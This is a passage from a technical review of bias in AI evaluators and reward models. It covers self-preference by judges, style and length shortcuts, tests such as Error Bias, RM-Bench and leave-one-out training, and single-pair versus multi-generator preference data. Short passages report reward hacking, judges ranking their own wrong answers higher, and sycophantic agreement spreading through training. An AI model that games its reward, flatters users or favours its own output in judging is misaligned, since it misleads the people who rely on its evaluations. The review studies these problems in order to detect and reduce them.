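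When choosing the better of two stories, no trained judge favoured the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point more than the raw model did. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten story prompts, but the increase was probably below about 3 points for a typical pair and below about 5 for the pairs that differed most. In these two model families, at least, a model that writes in a narrower style does not necessarily favour that style when judging others' writing.

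Training changed other biases more. Zephyr's bias towards longer stories more than doubled, and OLMo's bias towards shorter ones grew. When asked which of two stories was more creative, both models became more influenced by the order of the stories. The creativity question also stopped giving reliable answers. Shown a story and the same words in random order, one Zephyr judge called the scrambled version more creative 87% of the time, although it usually chose the real story when asked which was better. Developers should therefore test the exact wording of a judge's or teacher's criteria on pairs with an obvious answer.

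Nik Khah and Bahreini did not let any judge read stories from its own model family, so their study can't show whether judges favour their own family. Each pair also combined stories from different training stages, which makes it hard to tell whether judges preferred predictable writing or the work of better-trained models. The training they studied was also meant to produce assistants, not evaluators.

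Evaluators keep traces of their base model after training, as Christian and colleagues found with the reward models they trained. They also examined the ten one-word replies that each of ten leading reward models scored highest. For the models built on Gemma, an average of five of the ten replies were about relationships, such as "love" and "harmony", and none were about individual achievement. For those built on Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

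The researchers then looked for the same difference in the base models. One can calculate the log-ratio behind DPO's hidden reward for any two models, not just for two versions of one. To keep words that neither model would ever use from dominating, they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. Across the shared vocabulary, "Freedom" got the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. A similar difference in word preferences appeared in versions of the models without assistant training, so it began in pretraining, when the models learned from large amounts of general text.

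Switching to another preference dataset had little effect on the gap between the finished reward models. The gap was still striking in a pair of reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, though that team's recipe also preserved the model's ability to write text, which may have protected the base model's preferences. To test whether a base model also passes on a taste in prose, a developer could fine-tune evaluators from two base models on identical pairs and labels, several times each, and compare their errors on each generator's text. Any consistent difference would come from the base models.

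## Testing whether the scores are neutral

Varied generators, balanced wins and a well-chosen teacher make an evaluator more likely to be neutral, but only tests can show whether it is. A developer can first check the data before training anything, then train evaluators with one generator left out and test each on text from the omitted generator. Finally, the developer can change the style of texts without changing their content and see whether the verdicts flip.

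### Auditing the data before training

For the audit, the developer measures the style features of both answers in each preference pair and trains a simple classifier to guess the label from those measurements alone. If the classifier does no better than 50% on new prompts, the measured features offer it no usable shortcut. Checking each kind of prompt separately is useful because a stylistic habit can predict the label one way in mathematics and the opposite way in essays.

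*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran such an audit on a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. The team then trained two classifiers to tell these answers apart. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the answer's length, number of sentences, average sentence length, punctuation density and variety of vocabulary. Across three subject areas, the classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time.

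Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably reveal the better answer, but 65% is still a sizeable shortcut. On the arts questions, the function-word classifier did better than 14 of the study's 22 evaluators, although it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own labels. Smaller imbalances can matter too. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that the rewards given by models trained on such data come to correlate strongly with length.

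Comparing the result with the source-only accuracy helps to find the cause. If the generator's identity predicts the label about as well as style does, unbalanced wins are the likely explanation. If source-only accuracy is 50% and style still predicts the label, either the teacher is biased towards that style or the style is associated with quality. Pairs labelled by a program can help to distinguish these two explanations, because the teacher's bias can't affect their labels.

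### Leaving out one generator at a time

For each of ten generators, the developer trains a separate evaluator on data that excludes every pair containing that generator's texts. The evaluator then judges the excluded generator's texts against those of the other nine, on pairs with trustworthy labels. An evaluator trained on the full pool judges the same pairs for comparison.

Leaving out a generator also shrinks the training set, so the comparison evaluator should be trained with the same number of pairs removed at random. The test should leave out the generator's close relatives too, so one that leaves out Kimi K3 should also leave out Claude. Training twice on identical data can produce somewhat different evaluators, so each version needs several runs. Ten generators with three runs each require 30 training runs, not counting comparison runs. A developer who can't do that many could leave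 out whole families instead of single models.

Comparing an evaluator trained on the full pool with one trained without a particular generator, G, helps to locate the source of a bias. If only the full-pool evaluator favours G, the bias came from G's texts in the training data. If both favour G, the more likely sources are the base model, the teacher, or another generator that writes like G. If only the evaluator trained without G misjudges it, the developer should expect similar errors with the next new model, even if the full-pool evaluator appears neutral on familiar ones.

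### Error Bias and the number of pairs it needs

*Preference Leakage* provides a suitable measure, called Error Bias. It takes pairs with human labels and compares two error rates:

Error Bias = (share of the pairs G should lose in which the evaluator picks G) − (share of the pairs G should win in which the evaluator picks the other answer)

A positive Error Bias means the evaluator's mistakes favour G. Suppose G should lose 200 pairs, but the evaluator wrongly picks it in 60 of them (30%). G should win another 200, but the evaluator wrongly rejects it in 36 (18%). Error Bias is the difference between the two rates, which is 12 points.

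Chance alone could produce some of that gap. The standard error is the square root of 0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200, or 0.042. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. The evaluator very probably makes more mistakes in G's favour than against it, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

To plan a test, the developer chooses the smallest gap worth finding. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), the number of pairs of each kind is

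n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.82) / gap²

For a 12-point gap this gives about 195 pairs of each kind, so the example was just large enough. For a 5-point gap it gives about 1,100 of each kind, or 2,200 pairs for a single generator. Finding no bias in a few hundred pairs therefore doesn't rule out a small one.

Testing more generators makes it more likely that a neutral evaluator will appear biased by chance. With a 5% significance threshold, ten independent tests of a neutral evaluator have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, so each test needs a stricter threshold. Several pairs from the same prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, so the developer should treat each prompt instead of each pair as an independent observation when calculating the confidence interval.

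A judge that reads two answers side by side may also favour whichever comes first. Chen and colleagues therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders. If it picked a different answer each time, they recorded a tie. If it picked an answer in one order and called a tie in the other, they kept the pick.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

*Preference Leakage* also tests whether simple remedies reduce Error Bias. The researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, without training it, and the pairs involved models such as Vicuna and Alpaca that had learned from GPT models' output. Error Bias was 17.8 without any remedy. Telling the judge to be impartial barely changed it, at 18.3, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly, to 15.6. Paraphrasing raised it to 18.7, although rewriting had helped in another of the paper's tests.

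Two other remedies adjust the judge's output. One estimates a single correction from a separate set of examples and applies it everywhere, which raised Error Bias to 20.7. The other, contextual calibration, uses similar examples to estimate a different correction for each kind of case. It lowered Error Bias to 7.3, the only large improvement. This may be because GPT-4's bias differed from case to case, so a single correction was too strong in some and too weak in others.

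The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, so the differences of a point or two could be noise. It also describes the pairs in two ways. In the main text, a related model writes one of the two answers, but in the appendix, GPT-4 itself competes against a related model, so it is unclear whether 17.8 measures favour towards GPT-4 or its imitators. Trained evaluators might also respond differently.

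Calibration can make an evaluator neutral without making it more accurate. In the worked example, lowering all of G's scores slightly might reduce the wrong picks from 60 to 48 and raise the wrong rejections from 36 to 48. Error Bias would then be zero, but the evaluator would still make 96 mistakes in 400 pairs, so a developer should report the total error rate next to Error Bias.

### Why quality has to stay fixed

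Error Bias can show a gap even when the evaluator is unbiased, because it compares mistakes on two different sets of pairs, and one set may be harder than the other. Suppose an unbiased evaluator errs on 10% of easy pairs and 40% of close ones. G is a strong generator that usually wins clearly and loses narrowly, so 80% of the pairs it should win are easy, but only 40% of those it should lose are. The evaluator wrongly rejects G in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of the pairs it should win, and wrongly picks it in 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28% of those it should lose. This 12-point gap is as large as the one in the worked example.

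Plain win rates are even more misleading. Chen and colleagues had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others, and the more accurate models picked themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.80 on mathematics. Most of this was what they call legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is right. Self-preference is harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. The largest Qwen2.5 model picked itself in an unremarkable 55% of all its mathematics comparisons, but in 86% of those where its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

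Even a high rate of harmful choices isn't proof of favouritism, so Roytburg and colleagues subtract a baseline:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the reference) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the same reference)

On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33%, but the excess was −5 points, so it did not favour its own answers over others'. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average of 54%, with an excess of +20 points. That excess was statistically significant but was based on only 20 problems. The correction also changed which models looked most biased. On programming tasks, the same Qwen model went from among the least biased to the most biased.

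The baseline also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and applied their baseline, the effect of reasoning was inconsistent, and Qwen models often favoured their own answers more. A developer can use the same control on a trained evaluator that writes no answers of its own by replacing G's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another generator.

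Open-ended questions rarely have answers that are equally wrong in any clear sense. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the team calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

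If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the rank bias is +2. The quality of the answer affects both rankings, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did.

| Judge | Comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher | Own score minus outsiders' score (scale of 0 to 5) | Rank bias |
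|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

As the table shows, a judge's win rate for its own answers can overstate or understate its bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin, and its bias was only a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below their competitors', yet still placed them higher than outside judges did. Raw scores are also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them but ranked them much higher than those judges did, which can happen when a judge is strict with everyone.

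The bias appeared even when the names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the model that wrote it, on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. This suggests that the bias comes from the texts themselves, though not necessarily from their style. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. The outside judges may also be wrong, and the physicians' review that could settle such disagreements was still incomplete.

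*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also shows why raw score comparisons can mislead. Across its ten judges, the average score a judge gave its own texts minus the average it gave others' ranged from +1.09 to −0.90 points, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Two of the judges used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings, and an evaluator that hardly distinguishes good texts from bad can look neutral simply because its scores vary so little.

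The rank comparison works well with the leave-one-out test because the evaluator trained without G can serve as the outside judge. The developer compares how this evaluator and the full-pool evaluator rank the same answers written by G. Since the two share a base model and a teacher, any consistent difference comes from having G's texts in the training data. The difference could still be an improvement if those texts taught the full-pool evaluator to recognise G's strengths, so the developer still needs labelled pairs to decide which ranking is right.

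### Changing the style and keeping the content

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a change of style raised a wrong answer's score above a correct one's. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66.

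The benchmark turns this into a systematic test. For mathematics and programming, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong answer to each problem. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a good answer, and people checked the result. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers, so that each exists in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine combinations:

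| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the preferred style in the Easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard pairs. An evaluator that judged only by style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. One that judged only by content would do equally well on all three, so the gap between the Easy and Hard scores shows style bias better than either score alone.

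| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, tested in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, tested in 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, tested in 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training, 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted with three targets, 2026 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
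| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted with fifteen targets, 2026 | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

Skywork's model had the highest average score of the nearly 40 that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, but it scored below chance on Hard. SOLAR, a DPO model, had the best Hard score among the top 20. Its Easy score was lower, which suggests a bias towards short, plain answers. A developer who looked only at the Hard scores would mistake that bias for resistance to style.

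The Gemma results come from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who started from a widely used preference dataset. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, calculated weights that should improve performance on Hard pairs while worsening it on Easy ones, and retrained the model with those weights. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs. On Normal pairs, where style doesn't help, it fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model had become less dependent on length and formatting but no better at recognising errors. A version with fifteen targets, one for each combination of difficulty and prompt type, lost less accuracy on Easy pairs but also gained less on Hard pairs.

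Both versions used the benchmark itself to set the weights, so the improvement might not carry over to other features of style. On RewardBench 2, which neither version used to set the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the reward models most robust to length and formatting are another team's, trained on 26 million curated pairs.

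Other recent methods leave the training data unchanged. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses the features in a trained reward model that respond to formatting, and it raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points across six models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier correction methods consistently raised accuracy on Hard and lowered it on Easy. Some loss on Easy is expected, because a biased evaluator gets many of those pairs right for the wrong reason, but a fall on Normal would be more worrying.

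Some evidence suggests that Hard accuracy matters in practice. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different datasets. Those with higher Hard accuracy on general questions produced writing models whose scores fell less when a separate benchmark corrected for length and formatting. Four models are too few to say how strong the relationship is.

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, but most of what identifies a generator is its word choice. A fuller test has one generator rewrite another's answers. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B paraphrase every answer in their benchmark, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but not the meaning. The average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, within the margin of error of about three points. This is reasonable evidence that the reward models were not relying on exact wording. However, one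 generator had written both answers in each pair, so paraphrasing had less difference in style to remove than if the answers had come from two generators.

Accuracy can also stay the same when paraphrasing changes an evaluator's verdicts. If 7% of verdicts go from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right, the changes cancel out, so the developer should count the reversals too. A stricter test swaps the styles, with A's answer rewritten in B's style and B's in A's. If the evaluator preferred A's answer before the swap and prefers B's after it, its verdict has followed the style. Someone must check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed content. Repeating the test with a second rewriting model helps show whether the first model's own style affected the result.

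### Benchmarks that reward the bias

A biased evaluator can score well on a benchmark with the same imbalance as its training data. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an evaluator can pick the one good answer out of four, using long answers from more than 15 models. Except in mathematics, GPT-4o scored the answers, the team selected one good answer and three worse ones for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the selection. A large share of the good answers came from proprietary models, and most of the worse ones came from smaller models. Huang and colleagues explain that weaker models seldom write an answer good enough to beat three others.

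Authorship still helps to predict the labels, even if they are all correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that proprietary models wrote 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. An evaluator that could tell only whether a proprietary model wrote an answer, and picked at random among the proprietary models' answers, would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o, which read the answers, scored between 46.5% and 59.6% on the four parts of the benchmark that use this format.

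The chosen answers are also longer, averaging 3,208 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that this needn't indicate a bias towards wordiness, since detail is part of what makes a long text useful. Their argument is fair for length, but it doesn't apply to a proprietary model's turns of phrase.

The original RewardBench has a similar flaw in its mathematics questions. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". This favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. An evaluator could learn in training to use the box as a shortcut, which would then raise its score on the benchmark.

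RM-Bench and Personalized RewardBench largely avoid the problem by having one generator write both answers in a pair, although in RM-Bench an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected answers to harmful requests. But same-generator pairs can't show whether an evaluator favours one generator over another, because a bonus for one generator raises both scores equally. Testing for this requires pairs with answers from different generators, including enough pairs in which the usually stronger generator wrote the worse answer.

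Human votes are one source of such pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched a public collection of about 140,000 votes on competing models' answers for cases in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer. A developer can also group an existing benchmark's items by which models wrote the answers. On Long-form RewardBench, the useful items are those in which an open model wrote the chosen answer and a proprietary model wrote at least one of the rejected ones, because an evaluator that simply preferred proprietary models would get them all wrong.

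## What experiments show when one generator is replaced by many

Curci and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on replacing a fixed pair of generators with a larger pool. They trained models to write answers and measured how many problems those models could solve, so their results are only indirect evidence about evaluators. Other teams trained similar models and found that a single pair of generators works about as well as many.

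### A single pair against the original data

Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Several generators had written the dataset's answers, and a language model had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but had two models from one family write new answers, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained small models with DPO on either the original or the new answers, for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each. They tested the trained models on seven benchmarks covering instruction following, truthfulness, science, mathematics and programming.

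The first pair was Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B. Training on the original data improved all six models by an average of 2.2 points. Training on the new answers improved three models and made three worse, for an average change of −0.4 points. Four other pairs, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, also did much worse than the original data on average.

To check whether the prompts suited only the model they were meant for, the team trained that model, OLMo 2 1B, starting from a version without preference training, and tested it on four of the benchmarks. The original data raised its average score by 4.80 points. The five single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best raised it by only 0.67.

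### Whether style explains the gap

Curci and colleagues believe that the models trained on single pairs learned stylistic shortcuts. Part of their evidence is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model's hidden reward is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Reward accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with single pairs than with the other kind of data, yet single pairs led to worse benchmark results. The team calls this reward hacking, which means that a model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

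That reading assumes the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both datasets, but the team held only the prompts fixed. A model with 32 billion parameters may answer far better than one with 0.6 billion, whereas two answers in the original data may be close in quality. The judge may also sometimes rank those close pairs wrongly. Large, consistent differences make pairs easier to rank, whether the model being trained relies on quality or style.

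The classifier that told chosen from rejected mathematics answers by formatting alone is stronger evidence for a shortcut. It had not seen the test prompts, so it could not have memorised the answers. This still doesn't show that DPO used the formatting. The team considered removing the style differences and retraining, but judged this impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and can't all be listed in advance.

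Curci and colleagues also argue that markers such as the hash signs before a final result can't reflect quality, because if the task required a marker, both answers would contain it. But a weak model may omit a required marker, which is a real fault.

Length bias alone doesn't explain which pairs trained the best models. Across the four models trained on all five pairs, the best pair was OLMo 2 32B over 1B, with an average gain of 0.95 points. Its chosen answer was longer only 44% of the time, which is consistent with length bias being harmful. But the Gemma 2 pair, which had the strongest length bias, produced a gain of about 0.5 points, while the two Qwen3 pairs produced almost none. When OLMo 2 1B was the model being trained, both Qwen3 pairs helped slightly and both OLMo 2 pairs did harm.

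### From two generators to nine

If the habits of particular generators cause the problem, adding generators should reduce it. Curci and colleagues tested this with two larger sets, both built without a judge. In the first, three large models wrote all the chosen answers and four smaller ones wrote all the rejected answers. The second had nine generators from more families, where size is a poor guide to ability (Gemma 2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5 4B), so the team sorted them into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming, and always preferred the higher tier's answer.

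The table gives the average change in points for the four trained models, with instruction following shown separately.

| Training data | All seven benchmarks | Instruction following | Other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, average of five | +0.42 | +1.47 | +0.24 |
| Seven generators, larger model preferred | +0.65 | +2.70 | +0.31 |
| Nine generators, higher tier preferred | +1.01 | +6.60 | +0.08 |
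| Original data, ranked by a judge | +2.54 | +9.53 | +1.38 |

Compared with the average single pair, the nine-model pool improved the overall result for three of the four models. The gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B. For Mistral 7B it fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The gain from the seven-model set was not always between those from single pairs and the nine-model pool. It was 0.49 points for Mistral 7B, higher than with the nine-model pool, and no better than with single pairs for Qwen1.5 4B.

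The benefit of the nine-model pool came almost entirely from instruction following. On the other six benchmarks, the pool gained slightly less than single pairs did. One possible reason is that the team used the instruction-following benchmark to form the tiers, which averaged 74%, 53% and 30% on it, so the pairs contained large differences in this skill. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tiers differed slightly more in grade-school mathematics (81%, 53% and 35%), where the pool brought no average gain.

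The pool also looks better when compared with the average single pair than with the best pair. The OLMo 2 32B and 1B pair gained 0.95 points across the same four models, almost as much as nine generators. Choosing the best pair after seeing the results favours lucky ones, but differences this small are uncertain in any case. One problem on the HumanEval programming test accounts for 0.6 points, so Mistral's drop of 3.05 points is equivalent to five problems. The team reports no error bars for the benchmark scores.

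Mistral is also a special case because it was one of the nine generators, so its training pairs included its own answers, sometimes as the preferred response and sometimes as the rejected one. It also had little to gain from training on these prompts, since even the original data improved it by only 0.52 points.

The training settings differed too. Curci and colleagues tried lower learning rates on most of the new answers than on the original data, because higher rates often caused severe losses. This made the comparison fairer to the new answers. But a very low rate barely changes a model, so some of the results near zero may come from models that hardly learned anything.

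### More generators or a better ranking

The nine-model pool closed about 28% of the gap between single pairs and the original data. Curci and colleagues chose roughly the same generators that had produced the original answers, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from something other than the number of generators.

The obvious difference is how answers were ranked. The judge compared individual answers, so a weaker model could win whenever it answered better. In the nine-model pool, a weaker model could never win, so source-only accuracy stayed at 100%. Even with a single answer, knowing its author was enough to predict with 83% accuracy whether it had been chosen. The top and bottom tiers wrote two thirds of the texts, and their answers were always chosen and always rejected, respectively. The middle tier wrote both chosen and rejected answers, so a guess about one of those is right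 half the time.

A judge could help by making the labels more accurate or by making authorship less predictive of them, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that adding generators can somewhat improve a trained writer even when authorship still determines every label, perhaps because the model must then recognise nine styles instead of two.

### The case for a single pair

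The claim that Curci and colleagues dispute comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than it could write itself. In one test, the team removed all answers by strong models from UltraFeedback. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO to prefer those same answers to worse ones raised the score to 64.5.

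This suggests a cheap recipe in which a small model writes every chosen answer and an even smaller one writes every rejected answer. Geng and colleagues compared it with the data for Tülu 3, an open model. That data came from a pool of strong generators, and labelling it with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. They trained the same version of Tülu, which had an average score of 57.2, on each dataset. The score rose to 63.0 with the original data and to 63.4 with answers from just Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B.

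*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of open models, used this approach with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Melikidze and colleagues included the same pair in their comparison of selection rules. For each study, the table compares data from a single pair of models with the best judge-ranked data from many generators. The benchmarks differ, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model trained | Larger over smaller generator | Gain from the pair | Gain from many generators and a judge |
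|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | +6.2 | +5.8 |
| Geng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3 7B, in development | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +5.7 | +5.5 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A text-writing model | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +13.7 | +12.0 |
| Curci and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.7 | +4.8 |
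| Curci and colleagues | Four other small models, average | Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.1 | +2.5 |

Only the last two rows show a clear disadvantage for the single pair, even though three of the studies used the same two generators. No experiment explains why. Most of the models in the last row had already had preference training, which leaves less to gain, but OLMo 2 1B had not. The models that did badly were also mostly smaller. Geng and colleagues found that training can harm a model when both answers are much better than its own, as when they trained Tülu to prefer Qwen2.5 72B's answers to Qwen2.5 32B's. That might apply to some of the pairs in the later study, such as when a model with one or two billion parameters is trained to prefer Gemma 2 27B's answers to Gemma 2 9B's. It doesn't apply when one of the answers comes from Qwen3 0.6B, because that model is weak.

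The length differences also varied. In the Qwen2.5 pair that matched the Tülu 3 data, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so training on that pair didn't teach a preference for longer text. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and a preference against endless repetition is reasonable to learn.

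The studies do agree on instruction following, which was better with judge-ranked data from many generators than with data from a single pair of models. On the instruction-following benchmark, Tülu scored 80.4 with its original data and 78.6 with the Qwen2.5 pair. The Olmo 3 model started at 83.2 and dropped to 78.6 with the Qwen3 pair, but only to 82.3 with the best judge-ranked data. In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, the average gain was 9.5 points with the original data and 1.5 points with single pairs.

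### How far a small difference in style can go

Geng and colleagues also provide the best evidence that DPO learns a style from a consistent difference between paired answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on pairs that differed in the number of headings.

| Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Headings the model wrote after training |
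|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the chosen answer had one more heading than the rejected one, DPO trained the model to turn nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the model's habits hardly changed. If the first model's implicit reward were used to evaluate answers, it would presumably give far too much credit to headings. The experiment is artificial because the pairs were designed to teach the number of headings, whereas ordinary pairs also differ in quality. But it confirms that DPO can push a model well beyond the style of the chosen answers, and that matching the feature in both answers prevents this.

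Less visible traits may also pass through such pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a tendency to agree with users that spreads through data on neutral subjects. Its experiments include training Tülu 3 on answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B.

Geng and colleagues analysed mathematically why learning from two weak teachers can work, and their analysis also helps explain when more generators should help. In their simplified setting, each model sorts inputs into two classes, and an arrow in a space with many dimensions represents it. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one:

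accuracy = 1 − angle/π

Preference training moves the student along the difference between its teachers:

new student = old student + λ × (stronger teacher − weaker teacher)

Here λ grows as training continues, and all the arrows start with the same length. The stronger teacher's arrow is closer to the right direction, so the difference between the two teachers' arrows contains a useful part as well as both teachers' errors. If these errors are unrelated to the student's own, short training improves the student, but in long training the teachers' errors outweigh the useful part.

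Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, with unrelated errors. The formula then implies that the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2% before falling towards 57%. Geng and colleagues considered only one pair of teachers, but the same calculation works for several. If the answers come equally from 20 such pairs, the useful parts add up while the errors partly cancel, so accuracy peaks at 83.1% and falls only towards 75%.

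In this model, training on a single pair can be useful and training on several can be more useful, so the two sides of the dispute are compatible. Curci and colleagues object that the noise in a fixed pair is systematic, and the calculation shows the harm it does when training goes on too long. But averaging over several pairs cancels errors only if they are unrelated, so it would not remove a habit that all the stronger teachers share and the weaker ones lack.

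### Differences in ability and differences in style

A pool of models can be diverse because the models write differently or because some are much better than others. Several experiments that seem to support using a diverse pool mainly concern differences in ability.

*Olmo 3* reports that updating an older pipeline with newer generators and a newer judge produced a trained model that scored 55.4, no better than the 55.5 with the old data. The suspected cause was that nearly all the new generators were too good, which left little difference between chosen and rejected answers. Having weaker models answer every prompt raised the score to 56.3, and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

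Melikidze and colleagues found something similar when they varied their pool of 30 generators. Training with only the 15 largest models produced substantially worse writers, while the 15 smallest worked reasonably well. A pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with all 30. They conclude that diversity matters more than pool size. But the ten-model pool combined models from both extremes of ability, and the experiment didn't compare pools with the same range of ability but different ranges of style.

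The style problem can return when the generators differ widely in ability. In the judge-ranked data for *Olmo 3*, a fifth of the chosen answers were at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected ones, close to the figure of 564 for the single Qwen3 pair. Using many generators and a judge had therefore not removed the length bias. To limit it, the developers discarded conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

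The developers also combined the two kinds of data, which raised the average score from 57.6 with the single pair alone to 60.4. They consider the two sources complementary. But more than two thirds of the gain came from a single reasoning benchmark, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra generators or the judge's labels produced the gain.

*More is Less* (2025) warns against using data from several models when training a model to be safe, but one of its main comparisons is no argument against a balanced pool. It compares two datasets, neither of which is a balanced pool. In the first, a fixed pair, GPT-4o's answers are always preferred to the trained model's own. The second consists of same-generator pairs, in which the trained model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them. Training on the second led to safer behaviour. This fits the idea that authorship is a harmful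 cue, although training on a model's own answers may have other advantages.

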